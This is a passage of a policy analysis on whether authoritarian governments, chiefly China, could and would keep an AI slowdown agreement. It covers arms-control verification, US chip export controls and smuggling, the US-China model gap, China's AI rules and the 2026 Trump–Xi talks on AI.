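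The Chemical Weapons Convention gave the United States until 2007, later extended to 2012, to destroy its chemical weapons, and it finished 11 years late, in 2023. Openness was part of the reason, since people living near the depots objected to burning the weapons and Congress told the army to develop other methods. Russia also missed the 2012 deadline, but it finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017. A few months later, men whom Britain identified as Russian military intelligence officers used Novichok, a nerve agent that Russia had never declared, in the English city of Salisbury. Counting only the years of delay would make Russia look better than the United States, even though hiding a weapon is much more dangerous than destroying declared ones late.

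Any such count also depends on which breaches outsiders discover. Suppose, with invented numbers, that open and authoritarian governments each break 20 agreements out of 100, and that outsiders discover 90% of the breaches by open governments but only half of those by authoritarian ones. The count would include 18 breaches by open governments and 10 by authoritarian ones. This hardly affects Simmons's results, because an importer who can't pay a bill will notice, but it could badly distort a count of secret weapons work. The bias can also go the other way, since intelligence agencies watch rivals more closely than allies, and few people suspected South Korea.

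### Inspection that reveals too much

Closed states may differ from open ones more in how much inspection they can accept than in how often they cheat. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) try to explain why rivals rarely negotiate limits on arms, even though arming is expensive and a deal could often produce the same outcome for less. They argue that inspectors have to see enough to establish that a state is complying, but what they see can also help its enemies, for example by revealing weaknesses or targets. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection can establish compliance without helping those enemies too much. In an appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both sides can arm.

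Suppose a country has ten military sites and its rival wants a 60% chance of finding a forbidden factory that could be at any one of them. Inspectors would have to visit six. If the country can't safely reveal more than four sites, no number of visits will satisfy both governments. But if the country is open enough that the rival already knows what half the sites are for, six visits would reveal only about three new ones on average, and an agreement becomes possible. Closed states face a worse trade-off because each visit reveals more. Inspectors who can question scientists in private also threaten a government's control over information at home.

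Coe and Vaynman find this trade-off in the arms races between the world wars and during the Cold War, and in Iraq after 1991. Iraq had good reason to fear inspections, because American intelligence used the UN inspections in the 1990s to eavesdrop on Saddam's security services. Khrushchev would have had a similar reason to refuse inspectors in 1960, even if he had intended to respect a limit on ICBMs, because they would have exposed his bluff about how many missiles he had. A closed state's refusal of inspection is therefore weaker evidence that it plans to cheat than it seems, though it still leaves the other side with no way to check.

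A closed state's willingness to admit inspectors can change. Vaynman argues in a later book that domestic political change, such as a new leader or social unrest, can make arms control possible, and that states that had expected deception then take a calculated risk on agreements with intensive inspection. The INF Treaty came two years after Mikhail Gorbachev took power. Willingness can also decline. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War* notes that in 2023, a year after invading Ukraine, Russia suspended its part in the transparency process of New START, a treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons.

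### How far this applies to AI

These studies do not support a claim such as "authoritarian governments are twice as likely to cheat". Someone who thought that any government had a 20% chance of breaking a demanding AI agreement might reasonably raise that to 25% or 30% for an authoritarian one. Raising it much higher, say to 80%, would require evidence beyond regime type, about the particular government and what it stood to gain.

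Even the finding on the rule of law, which seems to count against China, is hard to apply to AI. Simmons's explanation was that investors avoid countries that break their commitments, so governments with a good legal reputation have more to lose. That depends on investors seeing the violation and objecting to it, as they can with a restriction on payments. They wouldn't see a hidden training run, and they might welcome it if they did.

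The argument about exposure applies better here. A Chinese engineer who knew that a pause was being broken would have fewer places to report it than an American engineer, and would risk much more by reporting it. A Chinese breach would therefore probably stay hidden longer, even if both governments were equally tempted to cheat.

AI is also hard to inspect. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe 2023) compares technologies by how easily outsiders can distinguish military from civilian uses, and by how deeply the technology is embedded in the armed forces and the civilian economy. Inspectors need to see more when the uses are hard to tell apart, and they learn more that is unrelated to the agreement when the technology is deeply embedded. Both problems apply to AI, in open states as well as closed ones. American companies guard their algorithms and trained models closely, and would probably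 object to Chinese inspectors in their data centres about as strongly as Beijing would object to American inspectors in Chinese ones.

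## AI development in authoritarian states under export controls and sanctions

The claim about ability is the easiest of the five to test, because other countries have been restricting authoritarian states' access to AI chips for years. The United States has withheld its best chips from China since 2022, and a large group of countries has cut Russia off almost completely. The United Arab Emirates instead accepted American conditions in return for chips.

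### American chip controls from 2022 to 2026

In October 2022 the US Commerce Department began requiring licences to sell China any AI chip above a certain performance, and tightened its limits on the machines that make such chips. Nvidia designed weaker versions for the Chinese market that stayed just within the rules. After the department tightened the rules in October 2023, Nvidia designed another chip, the H20, to fit them. In April 2025 the department required a licence for the H20 too.

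The United States then loosened its policy. It allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, but Chinese regulators soon banned companies from buying the chip, ostensibly to promote Chinese alternatives, according to the Institute for Progress, an American think tank. In December the Trump administration announced that it would approve sales of the H200, which McGuire, in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, calls the most powerful AI chip Washington had ever approved for China. Under the conditions listed in the Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026), shipments to China could not exceed half of equivalent shipments to American users, and exporters had to identify the final users and prevent unauthorised remote access. In April 2026 Trivium China was still noting the lack of H200 imports.

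The United States also tried to control access to chips outside China. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, a plan to cap chip imports for most of the world. Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs* (2025) puts the cap for each country in the middle tier, which included Switzerland and Saudi Arabia, at the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips over three years. The Trump administration dropped the plan that May. On 31 May 2026, the Commerce Department extended its licensing requirement to any buyer with a Chinese parent company. *China's Open-Weight Takeover*, a report by the investor Wing VC, says this closed the offshore loophole, but Chinese developers could still rent chips owned by others.

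The Commerce Department announced a rule on rented computing on 16 November 2026. It restricts exports to data centres that sell "significant volumes" of computing to companies from countries under an American arms embargo, which include China, Iran and Russia, according to ChinaTechNews' *US Tightens Advanced AI Chip Export Restrictions On China* (2026). The rule also requires licences for exports to five more countries, which Bureaucracy Times' *Washington Tightens AI Chip Controls in Five Countries, but Enforcement Questions Remain* (2026) names as Singapore, Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia and Brazil. It took effect on 19 November, the day Trump met Xi Jinping in Shenzhen.

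The embargo on Chinese developers has always been incomplete. Washington took years to close some gaps and reopened others.

### Stockpiles and permitted chips

The simplest way to carry on was to buy permitted chips early. Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent spent billions hoarding Nvidia chips, TechCentral reports. DeepSeek trained the model behind its chatbot on H800s, one of the weaker versions that Nvidia sold to China before the October 2023 tightening. According to *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the inputs to AI, China imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s before the licence requirement. Together those had the computing power of about 220,000 H100s, a chip that went on sale in 2022. Analysts use the H100-equivalent as a unit for adding up chips of different strengths.

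Stockpiled chips lose value quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the average chip Nvidia sells in 2026 can do about as much work as four H100s, so a stockpile that seemed large in 2023 is modest by current standards.

### Huawei and the Chinese chip industry

China's leading AI chips are the Ascend series from Huawei, a telecommunications company. SMIC, China's largest chip manufacturer, makes a growing share of them. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei produced 800,000 Ascend chips in 2025 and will produce 1.5 million in 2026, against 5.9 million for Nvidia. The gap in performance per chip is even larger. Huawei's newest chip, the Ascend 950, does roughly half as much arithmetic as Nvidia's H100. Huawei's 2026 output comes to about 880,000 H100-equivalents, less than 4% of Nvidia's 23 million. At the end of Epoch AI's uncertainty range most favourable to Huawei, the figure is 6%.

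Two shortages explain most of this. American and allied rules keep the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon, out of China. So SMIC's best mass-production process fits 113 million transistors into a square millimetre, about half as many as the Taiwanese company TSMC achieves for Nvidia. The other shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, stacked memory chips that feed data to the processor fast enough to keep it busy. Huawei's main AI chip of 2025 contained processors made by TSMC and memory from two South Korean companies. Of the 1.5 million chips that Epoch AI expects in 2026, about 510,000 depend on foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smugglers brought in.

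Epoch AI assumes that the stockpile of foreign high-bandwidth memory will run out this year. If Huawei then had only Chinese memory, its output could stay at around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028. Even if smugglers brought in ten times as much memory as China produced, Huawei's output would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's in 2028.

Huawei compensates for weak chips by connecting more of them. One of its systems links 384 of its Ascend chips, whereas Nvidia's standard rack links 72 chips. Ren Zhengfei, Huawei's founder, told the *People's Daily* in 2025 that with clustering there was "no need to worry" about the American restrictions. The approach works, but it takes more electricity and more chips, and Huawei is short of chips. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei's large data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, which SpaceX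 runs in Tennessee.

Developers also dislike working with Chinese chips. The chips' software is buggy, unstable and badly documented, according to Epoch AI, so Chinese laboratories prefer to train on Western chips when they can get them. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, by the American defence think tank CNAS, counted only two notable models developed in China by 2025 that were trained on Chinese chips. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, reported that using Huawei chips had delayed DeepSeek's next model.

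China's AI chip industry is growing fast. Futurum's *Escape Velocity* puts Huawei's quarterly AI chip revenue at $340 million in late 2023 and $4.73 billion in late 2025, and predicts that China will stop depending on foreign suppliers of these chips in 2027 or 2028. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Both forecasts could come true, because a country can stop needing foreign chips well before its own are as good.

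### Computing rented abroad

Chinese engineers can train a model on chips in Malaysia as easily as on chips in Shanghai, and until November 2026 American rules generally allowed it. Nobody outside the cloud companies knows how much of this happens. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* puts the amount between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper figure is the most that could be available, not a likely amount. Even the lower figure would add about a third to the compute inside China, which was roughly 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's figures.

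When Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified in December, the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports of Chinese developers using American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). Renting is the most fragile way to continue AI development under restrictions, because the data centre's owner can cut off access in an afternoon and can see at least roughly how much computing the tenant uses.

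### Smuggling

Epoch AI estimated the number of AI chips smuggled into China in two ways. On the export side, it added up the chips that indictments and news investigations describe as diverted or missing. These came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, and Epoch AI then adjusted the figure for possibly false allegations and undetected smuggling. On the Chinese side, it multiplied the number of dealers in banned chips by the volume each was likely to handle. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents, about a third of China's total AI compute, with a 90% chance that the true number is between 290,000 and 1.6 million. At the top of that range, smuggled chips would make up most of China's AI compute.

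The range is wide mainly because nobody knows what share of smuggling is discovered. Epoch AI allowed for anything from 10% to 80%. Other estimates are similar. CNAS estimated 140,000 chips for 2024, and an analyst at the newsletter ChinaTalk estimated 452,000 H100-equivalents over two years. Their agreement is less reassuring because the estimates are not fully independent. The ChinaTalk analyst built on the CNAS figure, and Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method. Trade statistics are a more independent check. In 2024 and 2025, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of server exports to China. Smuggling would easily explain the difference, though customs errors might account for some of it.

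Quartz reports that Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang consistently maintained there was "no evidence of any AI chip diversion", arguing that servers weighing nearly two tons were easy to track, and that a senior Commerce Department official contradicted him. On 3 December 2026 he told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman, 2026, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*). Huang had never before acknowledged smuggling to China, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). In his written evidence, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he added that no company could stop the smuggling alone, and that he believed Nvidia had not sold restricted chips to any customer it thought was diverting them.

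This admission deserves more weight than the earlier denials because Nvidia stands to lose sales if Congress tightens the rules. The indictments had already made smuggling hard to doubt, and the admission confirms it, but it doesn't show how much is smuggled.

The sources of compute compare roughly as follows, though the periods differ and the rows cannot simply be added together.

| Source | Period | H100-equivalents |
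|---|---|---|
| Legal H20 imports (Epoch AI) | 2024 to April 2025 | About 220,000 |
| Smuggled chips (Epoch AI) | Up to the end of 2025 | 660,000 (290,000 to 1.6 million) |
| Huawei's production (Epoch AI) | 2026, forecast | 880,000 |
| Rented abroad (*How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*) | At one time | 670,000 to 9 million |
| Nvidia's production, for comparison (Epoch AI) | 2026, forecast | 23 million |

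### Training with less compute

Chinese developers also learned to get more out of the chips they had. DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations to train, according to Epoch AI. That is about a fifth of the estimate for GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model, yet R1 scores far higher on Epoch AI's index, which combines many tests. Kimi K2 Thinking, released by the Beijing company Moonshot in November 2025, took about as much computing as R1 and scored 145 on the index. Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, scored 147 and took about 120 times as much computing, by an estimate that Epoch AI calls speculative.

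This efficiency is real, but it isn't unique to China. In August 2025 OpenAI released a small model, gpt-oss-120b, that took about as much compute to train as R1 and matched R1's original score. Developers everywhere need less compute each year to reach a given level, and those with more chips can apply the same methods on a larger scale. DeepSeek also publishes many of its methods, so its American competitors can use them.

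AI companies need chips to test ideas and serve customers as well as to train models. CSIS's *The AI Diffusion Framework* identifies running models, rather than training them, as a persistent bottleneck for China. SemiAnalysis reports that Chinese companies adapted, for instance by processing many users' requests together, but that most of DeepSeek's answers still came from Western hardware.

### Learning from American models

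Distillation is another way to save compute. A developer asks a finished model a very large number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. American agencies have accused Chinese developers of doing this, but outsiders can't tell how much it has contributed to Chinese models, because an answer looks much the same whether a laboratory copied it or its own model worked it out.

Distillation, which trains a model on another model's answers, can bring a follower close to a model that someone else has released, but not much beyond it. Heavy use of distillation would therefore produce a steady lag of some months, which is what China has. A shortage of chips would produce the same lag, so the lag alone is not enough to tell which matters more. The recent crackdown on distillation by American companies may help to distinguish their effects. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are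 under threat as models may fall behind*, reported in late November that Chinese models could fall up to nine months behind, and blamed both the crackdown and the export controls.

### How far behind China is

About 10% of the AI compute sold or made since 2022 has ended up in China and 72% in the United States, according to customs and production data in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* gives China 11%, measured by electrical power, but takes that figure from another Epoch AI dataset, so it does not independently confirm the 10% estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026) treats its own figures for China as lower bounds because much of the country's computing infrastructure is opaque. The 10% also excludes compute that Chinese companies rent abroad.

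The gap between Chinese and American models is much smaller than the gap in compute. In April 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body that tests AI models, examined DeepSeek V4 Pro and judged it the most capable Chinese model it had tested. It performed about as well as GPT-5, which OpenAI had released eight months earlier (CAISI, 2026). On Epoch AI's index, Chinese models trailed American ones by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with a range of four to 14 months. Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, give a rougher indication for 2026, since the best of them are mostly Chinese. Epoch AI reports that they have trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January.

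Other measures make the gap look almost negligible. ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports a Bloomberg Intelligence estimate of 6% for June, and *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state newspaper China Daily, put the difference at about 3% in October. The choice of tests accounts for much of the disagreement, as some of CAISI's results show.

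| Test | GPT-5.5 (American) | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (PUMaC 2024) | 96% | 96% |
| Graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond) | 96% | 90% |
| Fixing software faults, public test (SWE-Bench Verified) | 81% | 74% |
| Rewriting software, unpublished test (PortBench) | 78% | 44% |
| Abstract puzzles, mostly unpublished (ARC-AGI-2) | 79% | 46% |
| Hacking challenges (CTF-Archive-Diamond) | 71% | 32% (partly estimated) |

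The gap in percentage points is necessarily small on tests where both models get nearly everything right. It is widest on harder tests and on tests whose questions the developers could not have seen. CAISI's overall ratings imply that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times those of DeepSeek's model, so GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93% of the time on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time.

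Although CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, which also runs the export controls, there are two reasons to doubt that it chose tests to favour American companies. It committed to the tests before seeing the results, and Epoch AI, which has no part in the policy, found nearly the same lag. Developers also choose their own tests. In July 2026 Moonshot published 35 comparisons for its new model, Kimi K3, which beat Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 in 30 of them, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) placed the model's hacking skills significantly below those of the most recent frontier models.

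An eight-month lag means that the United States had an equally good model eight months ago. China could take more or less than eight months to match today's best American model, depending on how fast each side progresses. If progress is speeding up, as Amodei argues, a lag of the same length means a larger difference in ability than it did in 2024.

Chinese developers mostly name chips as their main constraint. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, said in a 2024 interview that the company's problem was the ban on advanced chips and had never been money. In January 2026 Justin Lin, who then led development of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the chance of a Chinese company overtaking the leading American ones within three to five years at 20% at most. He said that serving customers used up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote a great deal of its own to research.

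### Whether the controls slowed China or built up its chip industry

Supporters of the controls cite Huawei's small output, DeepSeek's delay and Chinese developers' complaints. Critics cite Huawei's soaring revenue and the narrowing gap between models. According to DW, China has cut its lag from as much as five years to a few months, using cheap open models that are "good enough".

We can't settle what effect the controls have had on China because we can't observe how it would have done without them. An eight-month lag could mean that the controls doubled a natural lag of four months or that they made no difference to a natural lag of eight. The gap has narrowed since 2022, but it might have narrowed faster without the controls.

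Other countries are a poor guide to how China would have done without export controls. European companies could buy as many Nvidia chips as they could pay for, and none of them has reached the frontier either, so access to chips is clearly not enough. Money may matter nearly as much. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI firms earn about 10% of what OpenAI and Anthropic earn together from AI, and King's College London puts American private investment in AI at about 12 times the Chinese level. With so much less money, Chinese companies might have bought far fewer chips than their American rivals even in an open market.

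It is just as hard to know how much of Huawei's growth the controls caused. China published its AI plan in 2017, five years before the controls, and a new state-led venture fund of about $138 billion invests in chips among other things. But companies that could buy Nvidia chips freely would have had little reason to put up with Huawei's software.

The two sides are partly talking about different rules. A ban on selling chips to China gives Huawei customers who would rather have bought from Nvidia. A ban on selling memory and chipmaking machines limits how many of those customers Huawei can supply. The first ban probably encouraged the Chinese chip industry and the second probably held it back, so a government could keep one and drop the other.

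Beijing's refusal of Nvidia's H20 chip is some of the better evidence that China's drive for self-sufficiency no longer depends on American pressure alone. Lifting the controls probably wouldn't end it. The effect on AI models is less certain, but the controls have probably delayed Chinese developers by some months. The developers themselves say that a lack of chips holds them back, and they keep paying smugglers' prices to get more.

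### Russia under sanctions

Russia shows that wanting to lead in AI achieves little without the means to do so. In 2017 Vladimir Putin told students that whoever led in AI would become "the ruler of the world". After Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, the United States, the European Union, Taiwan, Japan, South Korea and others stopped selling it advanced chips. Russia has no chipmaker close to SMIC's level. Its best-known civilian models come from the state-controlled bank Sberbank and the search company Yandex, and neither has produced a frontier model.

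Sanctions are only part of the reason Russia lags in AI. It was well behind before 2022, its economy is roughly a tenth the size of China's, and many of its programmers left after the invasion. In 2024 Yandex's Dutch parent company sold the Russian business. The parent, renamed Nebius, now runs data centres full of Nvidia chips in Europe and the United States, with many of the same engineers. Because Russia lost skilled people as well as access to chips, its experience can't show what sanctions would do to a country that kept its people.

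Russia can still use good AI that it could not have built. Chinese companies publish open-weight models, and Russian developers adapt them. T-Bank, a large Russian bank, built its T-Pro model on Alibaba's Qwen. A state far behind in training models may therefore be only months behind in the models it can run, as long as someone keeps publishing open-weight models.

### The United Arab Emirates' bargain

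The United Arab Emirates, a federation of hereditary monarchies with plenty of money and cheap energy, developed its own Falcon models, which were among the best open-weight models of 2023. But the country needed American chips, and US officials worried that its main AI company, G42, was too close to China. G42 agreed to remove Huawei equipment and sell its Chinese investments, and in April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in it under an agreement that the US and UAE governments backed.

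A larger deal followed in May 2025, when Trump visited Abu Dhabi and the two governments announced a five-gigawatt data-centre campus. That is enough power for about 3.5 million H100s, at about 1.4 kilowatts for each chip and its cooling, or about 70 times the cap that the Biden plan would have set for a country in the middle tier. According to press reports at the time, the Emirates could import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with about a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies operating there. The Commerce Department did not approve a first direct sale to G42 until November 2025, when it allowed up to 35,000 advanced chips, subject to security and reporting requirements.

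The United Arab Emirates accepted foreign conditions on its AI industry, including reporting to another state and giving up a Chinese partner, so an authoritarian government evidently can accept such conditions. But these were easy to accept because they brought the Emirates far more compute than it could otherwise have had. Washington can also withhold the next shipment if the Emirates breaks them. Under a pause, a government would have to accept less AI, and no supplier could punish a breach. Unlike China, the Emirates also depends on the United States for its defence.

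### Getting round an embargo and keeping a promise

The past four years suggest that China can stay within about a year of the frontier under a leaky embargo, but nothing so far shows that it could take the lead. Its progress has also relied heavily on foreign inputs, including Taiwanese processors, Korean memory, Malaysian data centres and, probably, the answers of American models. An embargo that all the suppliers enforced would hurt much more than the one China has faced.

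Even that would not stop China from training models. By a rough calculation, 10,000 H100-equivalents could repeat the training of Kimi K2 Thinking in about two weeks, and Huawei should produce almost 90 times that many in 2026. A tight embargo would limit how large models become, how many experiments labs can run and how many customers they can serve. It would least affect a government that wanted one model of last year's standard and did not need to sell it.

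None of this is good evidence that China would break an agreement to slow down, because it never agreed to the export controls. Epoch AI points out that selling the banned chips isn't illegal inside China. The people in its list of smuggling cases are mostly brokers and company employees, many of them outside China, along with one college student. Open states also get around their rivals' wishes. In the 1960s the CIA used front companies to buy Soviet titanium for spy planes it meant to use against the Soviet Union, and people don't generally cite this as a sign that the United States breaks treaties. A government would try to escape a rival's embargo whether or not it kept its own agreements, so the attempt is very weak evidence of whether it would keep one.

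The H200 licences could provide more relevant evidence of whether China keeps its commitments, because the buyers accept conditions. If Chinese companies agreed to keep the chips from other users and then passed them to the military with official approval, they would be breaking an undertaking, and it would be fair to expect other breaches. Smuggling is more relevant to whether China could hide a programme than to whether it would keep its word. The brokers who now bring in chips could later supply a secret programme, and an inspector counting China's chips would have to start from an estimate of the smuggled ones that could be wrong by hundreds of thousands.

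## China's rules for its own AI developers and its answer to calls for a slowdown

China's response to the chip controls is weak evidence of how badly its government wants to build the most powerful AI it can. Better evidence comes from the limits Beijing has chosen to place on its own companies and from its reaction in the autumn of 2026, when the heads of American AI companies asked the industry to slow down.

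### What Chinese developers have to do

China regulates AI heavily but has no general AI law. *Chinese Leaders Reject Calls From Anthropic & OpenAI To Slow Down* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that Beijing confirmed in May it was speeding up work on such a law. For now, developers follow separate rules on recommendation algorithms, deepfakes and generative AI. The main regulator is the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also oversees internet censorship.

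The generative AI rules took effect in August 2023. A company must carry out a security assessment and register with the CAC before it offers the Chinese public a chatbot that could influence opinion. A technical standard for the assessment requires at least 2,000 test questions covering 31 risks, from inciting subversion to discrimination and the theft of trade secrets. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a separate set of questions that it ought to refuse, and no more than 5% of a third set, which includes questions about China's political system and history. A company therefore can't pass by making its chatbot avoid politics altogether. The CAC had registered 302 services by the end of 2024.

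Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video, both visibly and in the file's hidden data. Users can ask for a picture without the visible label, but the company must keep a record of the request for at least six months.

Two other documents deal with AI risks more broadly. An official standards committee published the second version of its AI Safety Governance Framework in September 2025. It covers AI that escapes human control and AI that helps people make nuclear, biological or chemical weapons, also the main worries of Western safety researchers. But the framework is only guidance. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, commits the state to monitoring AI risks and, in the same article, to supporting algorithms, training data and computing infrastructure.

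| Rule | In force | Covers | Limits how capable a model may be? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generative AI measures | August 2023 | Services offered to the Chinese public | No |
| Labelling measures | September 2025 | AI-generated content online | No |
| AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0 | September 2025, as guidance | AI risks in general, including loss of control | No, but recommends precautions |
| Cybersecurity Law amendment | January 2026 | General duties of the state | No |

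### Who is exempt, and what regulators enforce

The generative AI measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use the technology without offering it to the public in China. A laboratory can therefore train a model of any size and use it internally, for example to speed up its own research, without registering it under these rules. The measures also don't cover the armed forces' systems, because the armed forces don't offer them to the public.

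The government added this exemption deliberately. Its first draft, in April 2023, lacked it and would have made companies guarantee that their training data was accurate. The final version, three months later, exempted research and required companies only to take effective steps to improve the data. Officials evidently did not want the rules to hold back development.

Delaying a release does not necessarily delay development. Baidu, the Chinese search company, demonstrated its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. Baidu presumably lost customers during the wait, but its engineers finished a stronger version of the underlying model in that time.

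Enforcement also concentrates on content. The CAC said that in the first stage of a 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI, it acted against more than 3,500 apps and other AI products and removed about 960,000 items of illegal or harmful material. Some of the products were unregistered, and others could undress people in photographs or clone their voices. The CAC lists the services it registers but not those it rejects, so outsiders can't work out how often it rejects them. There is no known case of Chinese regulators stopping a training run because a model was becoming too powerful.

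These rules are therefore poor evidence that Beijing would limit AI capabilities, though people sometimes cite them as proof that China is already more cautious than the United States. China is stricter about what a chatbot may tell the public, but that has little to do with how capable the underlying model is allowed to become. Beijing could probably add a limit on training fairly easily if it wanted one, since it already registers AI services and can keep a product off the market for months.

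### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, China's minister of state security, published an essay on AI in the CAC's magazine on 13 September 2026, the day after Amodei published his call for a slowdown. Chen had probably finished the magazine essay before Amodei's call appeared, so it more likely reflects Beijing's existing worries than a response to Amodei.

金融界's *中国国家安全部部长：人工智能发展带来六大风险挑战* (2026), a summary on a Chinese financial news site, lists the six risks:

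1. Hostile forces could use deepfakes and automated accounts to spread political rumours cheaply, which would threaten the political system.
2. AI makes cyberattacks easier. Chen named two American models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber.
3. Foreign intelligence services can use AI to collect secrets, and Chinese users leak data by putting it into foreign AI products.
4. Countries with a lead in AI use export controls and closed software to keep others behind.
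5. Opaque algorithms and automated decisions could disrupt society, and the law is lagging behind.
6. AI is changing warfare, and the side with the better algorithms will hold the initiative.

Four of these risks are mainly about what foreign states and other enemies could do to China with AI, or by withholding it. None is the risk Amodei emphasised, that developers might lose control of self-improving systems. A slowdown would help with some of these risks, since China would be safer if American models were worse at hacking. But someone who worries mainly about foreign AI also has a reason to want better Chinese AI, and Chen told readers to seize the opportunities as well as guard against the dangers.

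China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports that Minister Chen called for the swift creation of a comprehensive system to prevent and control AI risks. Cowhig (2026), in *2026: PRC State Security on AI and National Security*, considers Chen's essay alongside the government's "AI Plus" plan to spread AI through industry, science, government and daily life, and concludes that China intends to advance on all fronts despite its concerns. These positions are compatible, since a government can want AI to be widely used and still want tight control over how people use it.

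### The foreign ministry's reply

China officially answered Amodei on 14 September, when a reporter at the foreign ministry's daily briefing asked about the calls for a slowdown. Spokesperson Guo Jiakun replied that "fear-mongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt the global governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026). Guo added that all parties should promote "the open and inclusive development of AI for good and for all".

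The ministry dismissed the proposals, but more vaguely than many later accounts suggest. Faisal (2026), in *China's AI Experts Reject US Calls to Slow Frontier Research*, writes that the ministry dismissed them as fear-mongering designed to preserve American technological supremacy. The remarks Xinhua published don't mention American supremacy. They also leave open whether China would slow down if others did, perhaps because a spokesperson has no authority to commit the country either way.

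### The Washington summit

Xi Jinping visited Washington from 23 to 25 September. The American side also had low expectations. On the 24th, Trump wrote that AI would be a big topic but that "I want to leave it exactly where it is", and that China felt the same (Political Wire, *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails*, 2026). So the United States made no offer of a slowdown for the Chinese delegation to consider.

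The two governments did agree on a regular dialogue about the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. They published separate accounts, the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026). ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two side by side, and the wording is almost identical. The main difference is that the Chinese text uses "AI" throughout, while the Trump administration calls all AI "super intelligence", or SI. The administration said that China had agreed to use the term.

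Neither text defines an incident. In *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, Berkowitz (2026) notes that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report, or what each side would have to tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could stop disputes from escalating. In *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026), Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both sides wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it very hard to "take aggressive action together".

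KSL's *Trump says working with Xi on AI would hurt US companies* reports that, four days after the summit, Trump said he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI because doing so would hurt American companies. He may have meant joint rules rather than a hotline.

### Shenzhen and the "minimum guardrails"

On 11 November, before the leaders met again, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said at a dinner in New York that the United States hoped to build a channel with China for reporting risks and to compare methods of testing models, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). The two governments had announced about seven weeks earlier that they had agreed on a channel, but it seems they had not yet built it.

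Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and several news outlets then reported that they had agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI. The phrase comes from an interview Trump gave to NBC. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) quotes him as saying "we think it's good to have at least minimum guardrails". The Danish newspaper B.T.'s *Trump: Kunstig intelligens blev drøftet med Xi* (2026) quotes him slightly more weakly, as saying that having guardrails, "at least at a minimal level", is positive. Both quotations may have been translated out of English and back, so his exact words could differ a little. In both reports, Trump adds that the two leaders did not discuss definitions.

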